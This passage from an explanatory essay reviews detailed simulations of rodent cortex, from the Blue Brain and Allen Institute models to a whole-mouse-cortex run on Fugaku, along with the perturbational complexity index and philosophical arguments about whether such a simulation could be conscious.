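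Circuits with the same average firing rates can also respond differently to touch. Recalibrating the version with rewired inhibitory neurons restored the average rates, but its whisker responses were much stronger than the original's in layers 2 and 3, slightly weaker in layers 5 and 6, and slower in every layer. The team kept the original wiring as its standard version because more of the data behind it came from rats.

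### Recreated laboratory experiments

The team next used a single combination of settings to recreate three more complicated experiments. All three use optogenetics, in which experimenters make chosen cells sensitive to light and then switch them on or off with a lamp or laser. The simulation imitates this by injecting current into the chosen cells. When the light would come from the surface of the cortex, deeper cells receive less current because less light would reach them.

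In the first experiment, Varani and colleagues had silenced the pyramidal cells of layer 4 in living mice while moving a whisker, and found that this changed the early voltage response of pyramidal cells in layers 2 and 3. Doing the same in the simulation reduced the response. Silencing a whole population affects everything it connects to, so the laboratory experiment could not show which route mattered. In the simulation, the team left the layer 4 cells active and removed only their direct connections to the pyramidal cells above. The response fell by almost as much, so in the model the direct connections account for the effect, rather than inhibitory cells in between. Removing connections from layer 5 made much less difference, and removing those from layer 6 made hardly any. These last results are predictions that nobody has yet been able to test in an animal.

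In the second experiment, Shapiro and colleagues had shown mice striped patterns of varying contrast while activating particular inhibitory cells in the visual cortex. The Blue Brain team fed equivalent patterns into the simulated touch cortex through its thalamic fibres. In one column, the firing of 228 pyramidal cells and 259 parvalbumin cells (inhibitory cells named after a protein they contain) depended reliably on contrast. Activating the parvalbumin cells changed the responses of both groups in broadly the same way as in the mice. Inhibitory cells containing somatostatin had also responded to contrast in the mice, but the team found none that did so in the simulation.

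In the third experiment, Prince and colleagues stimulated pyramidal cells in slices and measured how much information about the stimulus they could recover from the firing of inhibitory cells. Stimulating ten cells was enough to recover a signal. The simulation used the calcium level and background noise of a living brain. Stimulating ten cells in it produced almost no recoverable signal, although stimulating 1,000 did. The modelers had expected a difference, because synapses are less reliable at the living brain's lower calcium level. The result is therefore more a prediction about living cortex than a reproduction of the original experiment.

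During peer review, a referee suggested testing the model for an effect seen in living mice, in which stimulating parvalbumin cells more strongly can paradoxically make them fire less. The team found the effect in layer 6, but only while also presenting high-contrast patterns, whereas the mice had shown it without any task or pattern. The referee proposed the test after the team had built and calibrated the model, so even a partial match is more persuasive than a match with data the modellers had chosen themselves.

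### Activity across the whole touch region

All these experiments used the seven-column block or part of it. The full model behaved differently in some respects. Isbister and colleagues ran it at five target firing rates, from 10 to 30 per cent of the published rates. Activity was stable at the four lower rates, but at 30 per cent the whole network fired in bursts, which they say may resemble epilepsy.

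This is awkward because 30 per cent is the team's own best estimate of the true rate and the target it used for the recreated experiments, although the busiest areas of the full model reached 30 to 35 per cent when the target was 25. The team treats the upper limit as a prediction about real cortex, but it may instead come from the substitute input, which was calibrated for the smaller block and not reduced for the full model. The longer connections in the full model give each neuron an average of 45 per cent more synapses from other simulated cells. Some neurons may therefore have received part of their input twice, once from those connections and once from the noise that had been substituting for them.

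The full model also produced patterns of activity that the small block could not. Different parts of the region became active independently, in patches with a radius of about 0.4 millimetres, and the area for the upper limb was consistently more active than its neighbours. Firing was most closely coordinated in the deep layers, as it is in anaesthetised rats, but short episodes of shared activity occurred only in layer 6, whereas in the rats they occur in layers 5 and 6. The patches with the most coordinated firing were generally those with the strongest long-range connections to one another, or patches immediately next to them.

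When the team simulated a touch in the forelimb area, the first response stayed within 0.35 millimetres of the stimulated spot. Other areas strongly connected to it responded 60 to 100 milliseconds later. In the main one of these, only layer 6 became active. A reviewer asked whether this happens in animals, and the team replied that they knew of no data to confirm it.

According to Isbister and colleagues, the model contains feedforward connections, which end mainly in layers 1 to 3, and feedback connections, which end mainly in layers 1 and 6. The simulated touch had travelled along a feedback pathway. Sirio Bolaños-Puchet and Michael Reimann have since studied these pathways in a separate paper. Signalling in both directions matters to several theories of consciousness, but all eight subregions of the model belong to the primary somatosensory cortex, the first cortical stage for touch.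 The model has no higher areas that could send the results of their processing back.

In other follow-up work, András Ecker and colleagues used the model to study cell assemblies, which are groups of neurons that tend to fire together, and how synapses change with activity. In 2025, Christoph Pokorny and colleagues examined how particular patterns of wiring affect the network's activity, and Daniela Egas Santander and colleagues examined how they affect its reliability. The original paper had already found that neurons in large, densely connected groups have an outsized influence. Internal connections shaped firing more in layers whose neurons belonged to more of these groups, and a small minority of very well-connected neurons accounted for most of that relationship.

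### What the reviewers objected to

In the reviews *eLife* published, the editors called the results solid but noted that the authors could probably have obtained them with a much smaller part of the model. The first reviewer of *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry* similarly complained that only one of the main figures showed simulations of the full region and that the rest resembled the 2015 work. The authors replied that they had to get the small block right before the large model would run stably, and that they hadn't known at the start whether it would.

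The same reviewer asked why the team had tested a model of non-whisker cortex mainly against recordings from whisker cortex. The team agreed that this was a weakness, but said they knew of no equally detailed recordings from the part of the cortex they had modelled, and that much of the data used to build the model came from whisker cortex anyway. This is a reasonable defence of the general method, but it means the model's closest match is with a neighbouring area.

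The criticism most relevant to consciousness was that the simulations do not correspond to an animal "performing a task or perceiving a relevant somatosensory stimulus". The reviewer asked what anyone had learned from them about larger questions, such as how the cortex predicts its input. The authors answered that they had mainly aimed to publish a well-tested resource, and they described perception and task performance as future work. The second reviewer wanted comparisons with more recordings from awake mice, including a study of how layer 4 filters out signals caused by the animal's own whisker movements. The authors deferred this to a future model of mouse whisker cortex.

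The first reviewer also doubted the claim that one set of parameters reproduces many experiments, because the team had varied the overall level of stimulation. The authors explained that the variation reflects uncertainty about the true firing rates, and that all later experiments on the seven-column block used one combination of parameters. After the revision, the reviewer wrote that the limitations "mostly remain" but that the paper now described them much better. By then the authors had released the full model for download, so other laboratories can run the missing tests.

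### What "in vivo-like" means for consciousness

The simulations support the claim that cells and synapses measured one at a time can combine into tissue that responds realistically to a brief touch. The model's activity resembles that of real cortex locally and for about a tenth of a second, so one can't reject the model as a candidate for consciousness on the grounds that its activity looks nothing like the real thing.

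The living animals used for the main in vivo comparison were anaesthetised rats. They provided the whisker responses that decided which settings passed and most of the firing rates that the team used for calibration. A simulation could therefore match these recordings perfectly and still resemble an unconscious brain.

The team also compared the model with recordings from awake mice touching an object with their whiskers. As one would expect, the model matched these responses best with higher firing rates and noisier input than it needed for the anaesthetised rats. This suggests that the same circuit can support both kinds of response. However, the recordings also differed in species and type of touch, so anaesthesia may not explain the whole difference.

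The whisker test also favoured short responses. The team rejected any combination in which a population was still more than 35 per cent above its resting level 75 milliseconds after the stimulus. That was sensible for imitating the response to a whisker flick under anaesthesia, but it would also have ruled out a circuit whose activity lasted longer or returned after the first response had faded. Several theories associate such activity with conscious perception.

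## Whole-cortex models and measurable signs of wakefulness

The Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, tests its detailed model of cortex against recordings from awake mice, which avoids one weakness of the Blue Brain comparisons. Its researchers have since helped simulate an entire mouse cortex. In principle, researchers could run a test on a model of that size that doctors use to look for consciousness in patients who cannot respond.

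### A patch of mouse visual cortex

Yazan Billeh and colleagues published the Allen Institute's model in 2020. It represents the primary visual area, the first cortical stage for sight, as a cylinder 1.7 millimetres across with 230,924 neurons. The 51,978 neurons in the middle are biophysically detailed, and the 178,946 around them are point neurons. The outer ring prevents errors at the edge of the detailed tissue, according to the Allen Institute's *About the model*. Even the detailed neurons are simpler than those of the Blue Brain models. They have active ion channels only at the cell body, so their dendrites conduct current passively.

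The model includes a stand-in for the lateral geniculate nucleus, the part of the thalamus that relays vision. Its 17,400 units turn any picture or film into spikes, so experimenters can show the simulated cortex images that have never been shown to a mouse. The cortex sends no signals back to these units. Each cell also receives about 1,000 random spikes per second in place of input from the rest of the brain. Billeh and colleagues adjusted the connection strengths within the simulated cortex until its firing rates were realistic. The model's neurons also preferred particular orientations and directions of movement, as neurons in real visual cortex do.

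Matching firing rates turned out to be too easy a test of the model. Rimehaug, Stasik and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering circuit mechanisms of current sinks and sources with biophysical simulations*, compared the model with recordings of electrical currents at different depths in the visual cortex. These recordings show sinks, where positive charge flows into cells, and sources, where it flows out. In most of the 44 mice with usable data, a brief sink appeared in layer 4 about 40 milliseconds after a flash of light. By 60 milliseconds, layer 4 had become a source, with longer-lasting sinks above and below it.

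The team measured the model's distance from this common pattern as the least "work" needed to move the sinks and sources of one pattern into the positions of the other. They scaled the result so that the mouse furthest from the common pattern scored 1. The original model scored 1.84. The team then rebalanced the connections inside the tissue, which brought all the firing rates within the range seen in mice, but the score for the currents fell only to 1.26. In other runs, moving synapses to different places on the dendrites changed the currents a great deal and the firing rates very little.

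The model had lacked feedback from higher visual areas, which process what the primary area sends them and send signals back. Many of these signals arrive on dendrites near the surface. Rimehaug and colleagues took spikes recorded from one such area in mice and fed them into the model. This produced the missing sink near the surface with a source below it, and the distance fell to 0.41, well within the range of real animals. The team had also reduced some connection strengths and moved certain synapses in layer 6 closer to the cell bodies, so feedback may not explain all of the improvement.

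The result is a reason for caution about the evidence from the Blue Brain models, which is based mostly on firing rates and their timing. It also shows that recorded input can make a model with no feedback loop produce the electrical signs of feedback.

*Multiscale model of primary motor cortex circuits* describes another detailed model, this one of the mouse's motor cortex. It deals more directly with the difference between behavioural states. The model has over 10,000 neurons and 30 million synapses, and receives input from seven thalamic and cortical regions and from noradrenaline, one of the brainstem's arousal chemicals. It reproduced activity from both quiet wakefulness and movement, as well as the effects of blocking noradrenaline receptors or inactivating the thalamus. A simulated cortex can therefore pass from one waking state to another if modellers change its inputs as a brain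 would.

### Nine million neurons on a supercomputer

In November 2025, a Japanese and American team presented the whole-mouse-cortex model at SC25, a supercomputing conference in St Louis. Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute and Tadashi Yamazaki of the University of Electro-Communications in Tokyo led the work. The model has about 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses in 86 connected regions, according to the University of Electro-Communications' *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* (2025). The biological data came from the Allen Institute's databases of cell types and long-range connections. Each neuron has hundreds of compartments, which makes the simulation biophysically detailed. A few years earlier, only point-neuron models had reached this scale.

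The team ran it on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer with 158,976 nodes, each a small computer. One second of cortical activity took up to 32 seconds to compute. Arkhipov told GeekWire that detailed simulations, even much smaller ones, often run thousands of times slower than real time. He also estimated that a simulation of a macaque's whole brain, with 6 billion neurons, would fit on the same machine.

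Only a whole-cortex model can simulate all the connections between cortical areas. In the Allen Institute's model of visual cortex, the input from higher areas was only a recording. A whole-cortex model simulates those areas too, so a signal can travel from one area to another and change what comes back. The Blue Brain team estimated that most of the synapses missing from their models belonged to axons from other parts of the cortex, and a whole-cortex model can include these synapses.

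A simulation that contains every region of the cortex may still leave out many of the connections. Dividing the simulation's 26 billion synapses by its 9 million neurons gives about 2,900 per neuron, whereas Markram and colleagues estimated that a neuron in their rat column should have about 5,900. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different species and different methods.

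The published announcements concern the simulation's size and speed. The Allen Institute's film shows the cortex in a resting state, with each neuron flashing as it becomes active, but neither the institute nor the university reports a comparison with recordings from mice. Arkhipov told GeekWire that the work showed such a simulation is technically feasible, but that getting one to run "does not mean that such a model is complete or accurate". The model's connections do not change with experience, it has no neuromodulators, and its sensory input is not very detailed. More computing power will not fix these gaps because, according to Arkhipov, the models need much more data than anyone has.

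The institute's announcement nevertheless lists "understanding cognition and consciousness" among the possible uses. To study consciousness this way, researchers would need something to measure in the simulated cortex that differs between conscious and unconscious brains. Average firing rates are a poor choice, since modellers can set them almost at will.

### How the perturbational complexity index works

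The best-known measurement of this kind is the perturbational complexity index, or PCI, which Adenauer Casali and colleagues introduced in 2013. It measures how complicated the cortex's response to a brief pulse is. When a person is awake, the response spreads to many areas, which respond at different times. In deep sleep, it tends to stay near the stimulated spot or spread as a simple wave.

Researchers hold a magnetic coil against the head and deliver a pulse that makes neurons in the cortex underneath it fire. They record the response with an electroencephalogram (EEG), which measures voltages through electrodes on the scalp. They repeat the pulse many times and average the recordings, which largely cancels out unrelated activity because it varies from one repetition to the next. They then use a computer model of the head to estimate which parts of the cortex produced the voltages.

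The next step turns the response into a grid of ones and zeros, with a row for each place in the cortex and a column for each moment after the pulse. An entry is 1 if activity at that place and time was significantly stronger than before the pulse, and 0 otherwise. A standard compression method, devised by Abraham Lempel and Jacob Ziv in 1976, then counts the different patterns needed to describe the grid. A grid in which every row is the same needs few patterns because most of it is repetition.

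The final score corrects the count for the size of the grid and the proportion of ones in it:

PCI = c · log₂L / (L · H), where H = −p · log₂p − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

Here c is the number of patterns, L is the number of entries in the grid and p is the proportion of entries that are 1. H is the entropy of the grid, which measures how unpredictable a single entry is if only p is known. It equals 1 when half the entries are ones and falls towards 0 when nearly all the entries are the same. The score ranges from about 0, for a grid that compresses to almost nothing, to about 1, for a grid with no regularity. A brain gets a high score only if its response is both widespread and varied. *A Compression-Complexity Measure of Integrated Information* (2016) describes these requirements as integration and differentiation, terms from the theory of consciousness that inspired the index.

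Researchers calibrated the index on people whose state they could judge in other ways. The same paper lists healthy people who were awake, dreaming or in deep sleep; people under the anaesthetics midazolam, xenon and propofol; and patients with brain injuries. Some of these patients were in a vegetative state, and others had locked-in syndrome, which leaves people conscious but almost completely paralysed. Scores are low in deep sleep and under these drugs. They are high in people who are awake, dreaming or locked in, so the index does not simply measure whether someone can move or respond. Claar, Rembado and colleagues (2023) write in *Cortico-thalamo-cortical interactions modulate electrically evoked EEG responses in mice* that the index detects consciousness in individual patients with fewer errors than any earlier method.

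Scores may be low in deep sleep because cortical neurons then tend to fall silent shortly after something makes them fire. Stimulated neurons that go quiet cannot take part in the longer exchange of signals between areas that follows a pulse in a waking brain.

*State-dependent brain responsiveness, from local circuits to the whole brain* (2025) lists other versions of the index for recordings from inside the brain, slices of cortex, and cell cultures. Claar and colleagues describe a 2018 experiment in which slices of ferret cortex gave more complex responses when their activity resembled wakefulness than when it resembled sleep. Few people would conclude that the slices were awake. The versions use different scales, so a slice's score can't be compared with a patient's, but the same contrast can appear in isolated tissue.

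### What the thalamus contributes in mice

Claar and colleagues wanted to know which circuits produce the complex response. They placed 30 electrodes on the skulls of mice and lowered thin probes into the cortex and the thalamus to record individual neurons. They then stimulated the cortex with brief electrical pulses while each mouse was awake and free to rest or run on a wheel, and again under the anaesthetic isoflurane.

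In awake mice, a pulse in the deep layers produced two peaks in the EEG, one after about 25 milliseconds and another after about 180. Cortical neurons near the electrode fired briefly, fell silent for about 125 milliseconds and then fired again. Neurons in the connected parts of the thalamus followed a similar sequence, and their second round of firing often came in rapid bursts. A pulse in the upper layers hardly affected the thalamus and produced no second peak.

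At first, the cortical neurons fired about 7 milliseconds before the thalamic ones, consistent with the cortex passing the signal down. In the second round, the thalamic neurons fired about 36 milliseconds before the cortical ones. The more thalamic neurons fired in bursts on a given trial, the larger the late peak in the EEG, and this correlation was significant in all 13 mice analysed. Claar and colleagues infer that the late response depends on a loop from the cortex to the thalamus and back.

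Claar and colleagues did not silence the thalamus to see whether the late response disappeared, so their inference is based on timing and correlation. It may also apply less well to people. The two clear peaks do not appear in human recordings, and they point out that mice have relatively more neurons projecting from the cortex to the thalamus, while primates have relatively more connecting one cortical area to another.

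The team scored each response with a version of the index that counts how often the signal moves between different states. Its values have no upper limit of 1, so they cannot be compared with the human scores. The average was 45.5 in awake mice and 16.5 under anaesthesia, and it fell in every mouse. For eight mice there were enough trials to separate running from rest:

| State (eight mice) | Average score | Bursts in the thalamus after a pulse |
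|---|---|---|
| Awake and still | 55.2 | common |
| Awake and running | 39.9 | rare |
| Under isoflurane | 14.0 | almost none |

These results cast some doubt on the idea that a high score requires the thalamic loop. Running mice had few thalamic bursts but still scored almost three times as high as anaesthetised mice. Awake mice that received a pulse in the upper layers averaged 35.6 even though the late peak was missing. The late response seems to add to the score of an awake mouse, but something else accounts for much of the difference between wakefulness and anaesthesia. This other factor need not lie in the cortex alone, since the thalamus of a running mouse fired faster than at rest and was still connected to the rest of the brain.

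The bursts themselves are not a mark of consciousness either. Isoflurane suppresses them, but other researchers have found bursts after stimulation in animals that were in deep sleep or under different anaesthetics.

### The index in simulated brains

Simulations have reproduced the rise and fall of the index without detailed neurons. In *A comprehensive neural simulation of slow-wave sleep and highly responsive wakefulness dynamics*, Goldman, Kusch and colleagues (2023) modelled the human cortex as a set of regions linked according to maps of the brain's long-range fibres. They represented each region with equations for the average activity of its excitatory and inhibitory cells, so the model has no individual neurons, dendrites or spikes.

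The model switches between wake-like and sleep-like states mainly through adaptation, the tendency of a neuron to become harder to excite after it has been firing. When adaptation is weak, the regions stay active in an irregular way that resembles wakefulness. When it is strong, activity builds up until adaptation silences the cells together, and then the cycle repeats, as in deep sleep. Acetylcholine and other arousal chemicals weaken adaptation in a waking brain, whereas the modellers change its strength directly in the simulation. A simulated pulse produces a more complex response in the wake-like state than in the sleep-like one.

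*Emergent complexity and rhythms in evoked and spontaneous dynamics* (2025) also calculates the index in whole-brain models made of simple units, using the same simulation software. It substitutes the voltage of each unit for the activity that researchers normally estimate from an EEG, then follows the usual steps of finding significant activity, compressing the grid and correcting for entropy. The paper adds a measure that needs no pulse and is based on how strongly each pair of regions varies together. This measure is low when all the pairs are nearly independent or all move in step, and higher when the pairs range widely between those extremes.

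*Computational Modeling of Information Propagation during the Sleep–Waking Cycle* (Razi, Moreno-Bote and Sancristóbal, 2021) describes a still simpler model that reproduced the spread of a stimulus, though the study did not calculate the index. The model coupled a few simulated columns, each represented only by its average activity, and drew on the hypothesis that synapses strengthen during waking and weaken again during sleep. In the sleep-like state, a stimulus affected mainly the column that received it, while in the wake-like state the effect spread to neighbouring columns.

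Adaptation and synaptic strength are different mechanisms, and Hill and Tononi's earlier model used a third, a leak of potassium from the cells. A wide response to a stimulus therefore does not show that a model uses the same mechanism as a brain. It is also not evidence that branching dendrites or individually placed synapses matter, since models without them produce it too.

### An EEG from model neurons

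Detailed simulations have a clear advantage here because they can produce an EEG from the currents that would create one in a head. When a synapse lets positive charge into a neuron at one point, an equal amount must leave the cell elsewhere. In a pyramidal cell, the two points may be far apart, and because thousands of these cells stand side by side, their small electrical fields add up. A point neuron produces no such field because current enters and leaves it at the same place.

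Modellers can therefore calculate the current through every compartment and, from that, the voltage at an imaginary electrode. Rimehaug and colleagues did this for electrodes inside the visual cortex. *In-silico EEG biomarkers of reduced inhibition in human cortical microcircuits in depression* did it for electrodes on the scalp, to look for signs that might help doctors recognise a loss of inhibition in patients. In 2025 Tharayil and colleagues computed an EEG from the 2024 somatosensory model.

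An EEG from the touch region alone can only show how that region would contribute to a real recording. The perturbational complexity index needs a response with room to spread, and even the full 2024 model contains only the first cortical stage for touch, so a low score might just mean that the tissue was too small. The Blue Brain team did not use the index in its main tests of this model, and Rimehaug and colleagues did not use it either.

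The whole-mouse-cortex model is large enough for the experiment. Claar and colleagues gave each mouse up to 120 pulses at a given strength and analysed 0.8 seconds of activity on either side of each pulse. Simulating the same amount of cortical activity, about 192 seconds, would take Fugaku about an hour and three-quarters at the published speed. The modellers would not need an EEG, because they could read each region's activity directly.

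Interpreting the result would be harder, because the version of the index used in mice depends on the number of trials and has no agreed value above which a cortex counts as awake. The useful comparison would be between a wake-like and a sleep-like state of the same simulation. The whole-mouse-cortex model has no neuromodulators to switch it between them, so its builders would have to add the neuromodulators' effects by hand, as the Blue Brain team did when it simulated acetylcholine in the 2015 column.

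### From a wake-like score to consciousness

Even if the simulated cortex passed, with complex responses in its wake-like state and simple ones in its sleep-like state, that would not be enough to show that it was conscious. Doctors use the index to tell apart two states of a human brain, which everyone agrees can be conscious, so its calibration shows only that a high score goes with consciousness in that kind of system.

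Every person in the calibration also had living cells, a thalamus and at least a partly working brainstem. Even if one of these is necessary for experience, the index would have performed just as well, because nobody lacked it. Locked-in patients are only a partial exception, because they have lost most of their control over the body but the parts of the brainstem that keep them awake still work. The human evidence therefore cannot show what a high score would mean in a cortex without a brainstem, living or simulated.

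If a computer stored an awake person's response to a magnetic pulse and played it back whenever someone pressed a button, the grid of ones and zeros would be the same as the person's, and so would the score, even though the computer was only reading a file. The index describes a response but does not show how it was produced. It was never meant to, since a doctor testing a patient already knows that the response came from a brain.

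A detailed simulation is much more than a recording, because its response to a pulse depends on millions of modelled neurons affecting one another, and a different pulse would produce a different response. Someone who thinks that consciousness depends on such interactions has a reason to take seriously the possibility that the simulation is conscious. That reason comes from how the simulation works and doesn't depend on the score.

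How the modellers reached a high score also matters. If they adjusted the connections until a pulse spread as it does in awake people, the score only confirms that the adjustment worked. The full title of *Emergent complexity and rhythms in evoked and spontaneous dynamics* says that the complexity in its models appears "after tuning". A high score would be more impressive if the modellers had built the simulation using only anatomy and measurements of single cells, and had not looked at its response to a pulse before testing it. Even then, the score would mainly be evidence that they had understood how waking cortex responds.

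A low score would not settle whether the simulation is conscious either. A running mouse scores lower than a resting one, and nobody thinks it is less conscious. The simulation might also score low because it lacks half its synapses, or because its thalamic input cannot respond to cortical activity.

The index is more useful for finding errors in such a simulation. Modellers could give the whole-mouse-cortex model a working thalamus, stimulate its deep layers and look for the second peak at about 180 milliseconds. They could then cut the connections from the thalamus and repeat the stimulation. Claar and colleagues did not carry out this test of the proposed loop in their mice.

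## Whether simulating a cortex could make a subject

No measurement of a simulated cortex's activity can show that it is conscious, so the case for a conscious simulation has to rest on an argument about what experience depends on. The argument has three premises:

1. Whether a system has experiences, and which ones, depends only on how its parts affect one another and not on what they are made of.
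2. In a faithful simulation of a cortex, the parts affect one another as they do in the living cortex.
3. The organisation of the cortex is enough for experience, without a thalamus, brainstem or body.

If all three premises are true, the idealised cortical simulation has experiences. The third premise raises the separate question of whether a cortex alone, even one made of living tissue, would be enough for experience.

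The first premise is a form of functionalism, the view that a mind depends on what a system does rather than what it is made of. Computational functionalism is the narrower view that a mind depends only on the computation a system performs, so any computer running the right program would have one.

### Replacing neurons one at a time

The best-known defence of the first premise is the philosopher David Chalmers's *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995). He describes a system's functional organisation by listing its components, the states each can be in, and how each component's next state depends on the other components and on outside input. The description must be detailed enough to determine everything the system can do. His principle of organisational invariance is that any system with the same functional organisation as a conscious system has the same experiences.

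To defend the principle, Chalmers supposes that it is false and that a silicon copy of his brain would feel nothing. He then imagines turning his brain into that copy one neuron at a time while he watches a basketball game. A chip replaces each neuron and responds to every input exactly as that neuron would, so his behaviour never changes.

If the silicon brain at the end has no experience, then experience must have either vanished all at once when a single neuron was replaced or faded gradually. Chalmers finds a sudden loss hard to believe, since no known fundamental law has such a jump in it. If experience faded, someone halfway along the series, whom he calls Joe, would see the players' bright red shirts as a dull pink while insisting that they are bright red. Joe would be rational and his brain would work as well as ever, yet he would be wrong about almost everything he experiences. Chalmers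 thinks it much more likely that the experience never faded.

In a second version, surgeons install a silicon copy of at most a tenth of the brain next to the original, with a switch between the two. If silicon and neurons produced different experiences, flipping the switch could change the person's experience from red to blue and back without the person noticing.

In the philosopher John Searle's earlier version of the replacement, the patient realises that he is going blind and wants to say so, but hears his own voice report a red object. Chalmers replies that nothing in the brain could correspond to this thought, since the remaining neurons are doing just what they did before and Searle would be unlikely to attribute the thought to the chips.

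Chalmers offers this as an argument from plausibility rather than a proof, and critics have found several gaps in it. Ned Block thinks it begs the question. If experience does depend on what the brain is made of, then replacing neurons would change it, possibly without the person noticing. Block also denies that Joe is healthy, since Joe's ability to observe his own experience has broken down.

In *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* (2025), Andreas Mogensen gives a reply that avoids both sudden loss and fading. Suppose an experience is a pattern of activity across a whole brain, and the pattern has to occur in neural tissue. As chips replace neurons, the pattern stays the same, but it becomes less clear whether the system still counts as a brain. Somewhere in the middle there would be no fact about whether Joe is conscious, so he would not be a conscious person who is mistaken about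 his experience. This reply requires consciousness to have vague boundaries and conscious brain activity to be holistic. Mogensen admits that both assumptions are controversial, but together they are enough to show that one can reject Chalmers's conclusion without accepting that Joe is conscious and mistaken about his experience.

Other critics, including Peter Godfrey-Smith and Rosa Cao, doubt that any chip could do exactly what a neuron does. Chalmers answers that his principle covers only systems that share the brain's organisation. This saves the principle but makes it less useful to anyone hoping for a conscious simulation, because the argument then relies on the second premise to establish that a computer can have that organisation. His thought experiment also replaces the whole brain, and the replacement stays connected to a body, so it does not support the third premise.

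### Simulated digestion and simulated chess

Searle's best-known objection is that simulating something is different from producing it. *Does brain activity cause consciousness?* (Gidon, Aru and Larkum, 2022) quotes his remark that no one could digest a pizza by running a program that simulates digestion. The neuroscientist Anil Seth makes the same point in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025) with the example that a computer doesn't get wet when it forecasts a rainstorm.

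One reply is that a simulated person caught in the simulated storm would feel wet. Seth points out that this assumes a simulated person can feel anything, which is the point in dispute.

However, the distinction does not refute the first premise either. A computer that calculates chess moves really plays chess. According to Seth, a simulation is certain to produce something only if computation is sufficient for it, as it is for chess but not for rain. To rule out a conscious simulation, one would need a reason to think consciousness is more like rain or digestion than like chess.

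Seth offers such a reason in his defence of biological naturalism, the view that only living systems are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. He starts from the theory that a brain perceives by predicting its sensory signals and correcting the predictions. Some predictions concern the inside of the body and serve to keep things such as blood pressure within safe limits. Seth thinks these predictions explain why emotions feel good or bad. Every cell, including each neuron, also stays alive by constantly rebuilding its own parts. A computer does not rebuild itself, and Seth sees no dividing line in a living brain between the machinery and the computation.

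This may well explain why animals have the kinds of experience they do. It is less clear that it rules out experience in something that is not alive, since consciousness that developed to help organisms stay alive need not be limited to them. Seth distinguishes the claim that we can understand consciousness only in the light of life from the stronger claim that consciousness depends on life, and says the first is easier to defend. He also allows that he may be wrong altogether.

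If the stronger claim is right, better modelling would not make a simulation conscious. A simulated metabolism added to the idealised cortical simulation would keep nothing alive. The surgeons' isolated living cortex might still be conscious, because Seth leaves open whether living brain tissue needs a body to be conscious.

Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru, in *On Biological and Artificial Consciousness* (2026), propose biological computationalism, a position between Seth's and computational functionalism. They accept that brains compute but deny that the computation can be separated from the tissue. Closer to Truth's *Malinkovic and Aru’s Biological Computationalism* gives two reasons. The first is that processes at different scales in the brain are so intertwined that no scale can be treated separately, an arrangement that saves energy. The second is that brains compute with continuously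 varying quantities as well as discrete events such as spikes, because they are made of fluid matter. Milinkovic told The Brighter Side of News that synthetic consciousness, if it is possible, "will require new forms of hardware".

Their view therefore allows for an artificial subject, but not one that consists of a program on an ordinary supercomputer. The view would be hard to defend if some level of description of the brain turned out to be self-contained, meaning that knowing what happens at lower levels did not improve predictions at that level. Engineers design computers to have such levels, which is why a programmer can ignore the transistors. Seth describes recent mathematical measures that could test whether brains have them too.

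### How detailed the copy must be

Chalmers thinks a copy has to include whatever affects what the brain can do. He thinks the level of whole neurons is probably detailed enough, but he would also replace glia, the supporting cells, if they play a part. The Blue Brain models meet this standard at some levels but not at others.

The simulations do compute spikes. If spikes were all that mattered, point-neuron models would do just as well, and most of the project's detail would be irrelevant to consciousness. Even at the level of spikes, the simulations are averages, not copies of any conscious animal. So even if Chalmers's principle is true, it does not imply that they are conscious.

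The models also compute dendritic currents, which may matter more. Aru, Larkum and co-workers have proposed that consciousness depends on large pyramidal cells in layer 5, which combine signals arriving on their upper dendrites with signals arriving lower down. Common anaesthetics disrupt the electrical link between these two parts of the cell. Blue Brain's simulated neurons include the dendrites needed for this link, which point neurons lack. However, the 2024 somatosensory model has no higher cortical areas to send signals to the upper dendrites, so its layer 5 cells lack much of the input they would combine.

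The models leave out glia and much of the brain's chemistry. In them, a transmitter affects only the synapse where it is released. Cao gives the example of nitric oxide, a signalling chemical that passes through cell membranes, so a faithful replacement would have to detect it in an enormous number of places. The Blue Brain team has imitated acetylcholine, but only as a setting the experimenters control. The model neurons also don't use energy or produce waste. According to research that Seth cites, some spikes in living neurons may prevent damaging by-products of metabolism from building up.

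Modellers can calculate the electric field around the simulated neurons, as they do when they produce an artificial EEG. But they calculate the field from the currents, and it has no effect on the simulated neurons. In living tissue, the field may influence when neurons fire, and some theories identify consciousness with the brain's electromagnetic field.

Digital computers also have to approximate continuous quantities, and because the simulated activity is chaotic, even a small rounding error eventually changes the spikes. This is probably not a serious problem, since a real cortex would not repeat the same spikes either, and experience can hardly depend on precision that brains lack. The whole-mouse-cortex model runs more slowly than a real cortex, but that may not be a serious problem either. Chalmers concedes that his switch experiment cannot directly compare a fast system with a slow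 one, but he thinks it would be arbitrary for speed to alter experience if nothing else about the material does.

The gaps in chemistry, glia and fields are good reasons to deny that existing models satisfy the second premise, but they are not objections to the idealised cortical simulation.

Even if the equations were complete, it is debatable whether a computer running them would physically realise the cortex's organisation or only calculate a description of it. In Chalmers's silicon brain, each neuron has its own chip and the chips act on one another directly, whereas a simulated neuron is a set of numbers in a computer's memory. If the whole-mouse-cortex model's neurons were spread evenly over Fugaku, each node would handle about 57 of them.

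Chalmers would count the simulation as a realisation of the cortex's organisation. He imagines tiny clerks replacing the neurons, then fewer and fewer clerks sharing the work until one does it all by updating written records. He thinks the system still has the original experiences, although its organisation now exists among marks on paper, and that the clerk does not share them.

Derek Shiller, another philosopher, thinks functionalists need stricter rules about what counts as a part. Without them, the water in a bucket might match the organisation of a brain for a moment, if someone divided it up in the right way. Shiller proposes, among other things, that a part must play its role through its own causal powers, and argues that current artificial neural networks do not meet this requirement. Integrated information theory also ties consciousness to the causal powers of the hardware rather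 than to the program.

### Replaying a brain's activity

Gidon and colleagues devised a thought experiment that separates a brain's activity from the interactions that normally cause it. A volunteer sees a green light and presses a button to report it, while a device records the spikes of every neuron in her brain. The experimenters then play the recording back in three steps:

1. An electrode in each neuron forces its voltage to follow the recording and overrides all signals from other neurons. Her finger presses the button again, because the neurons that control it fire as before.
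2. The experimenters block every synapse in the brain. The firing stays the same, since the electrodes already control it.
3. Surgeons cut out the visual cortex, keep it alive and eventually move it away from the rest of the brain, while the playback continues in both.

At each step, Gidon and colleagues ask whether the person sees green. Someone who answers yes every time has no obvious reason to object to further cuts, and must eventually accept that a single experience can arise from neurons scattered far apart.

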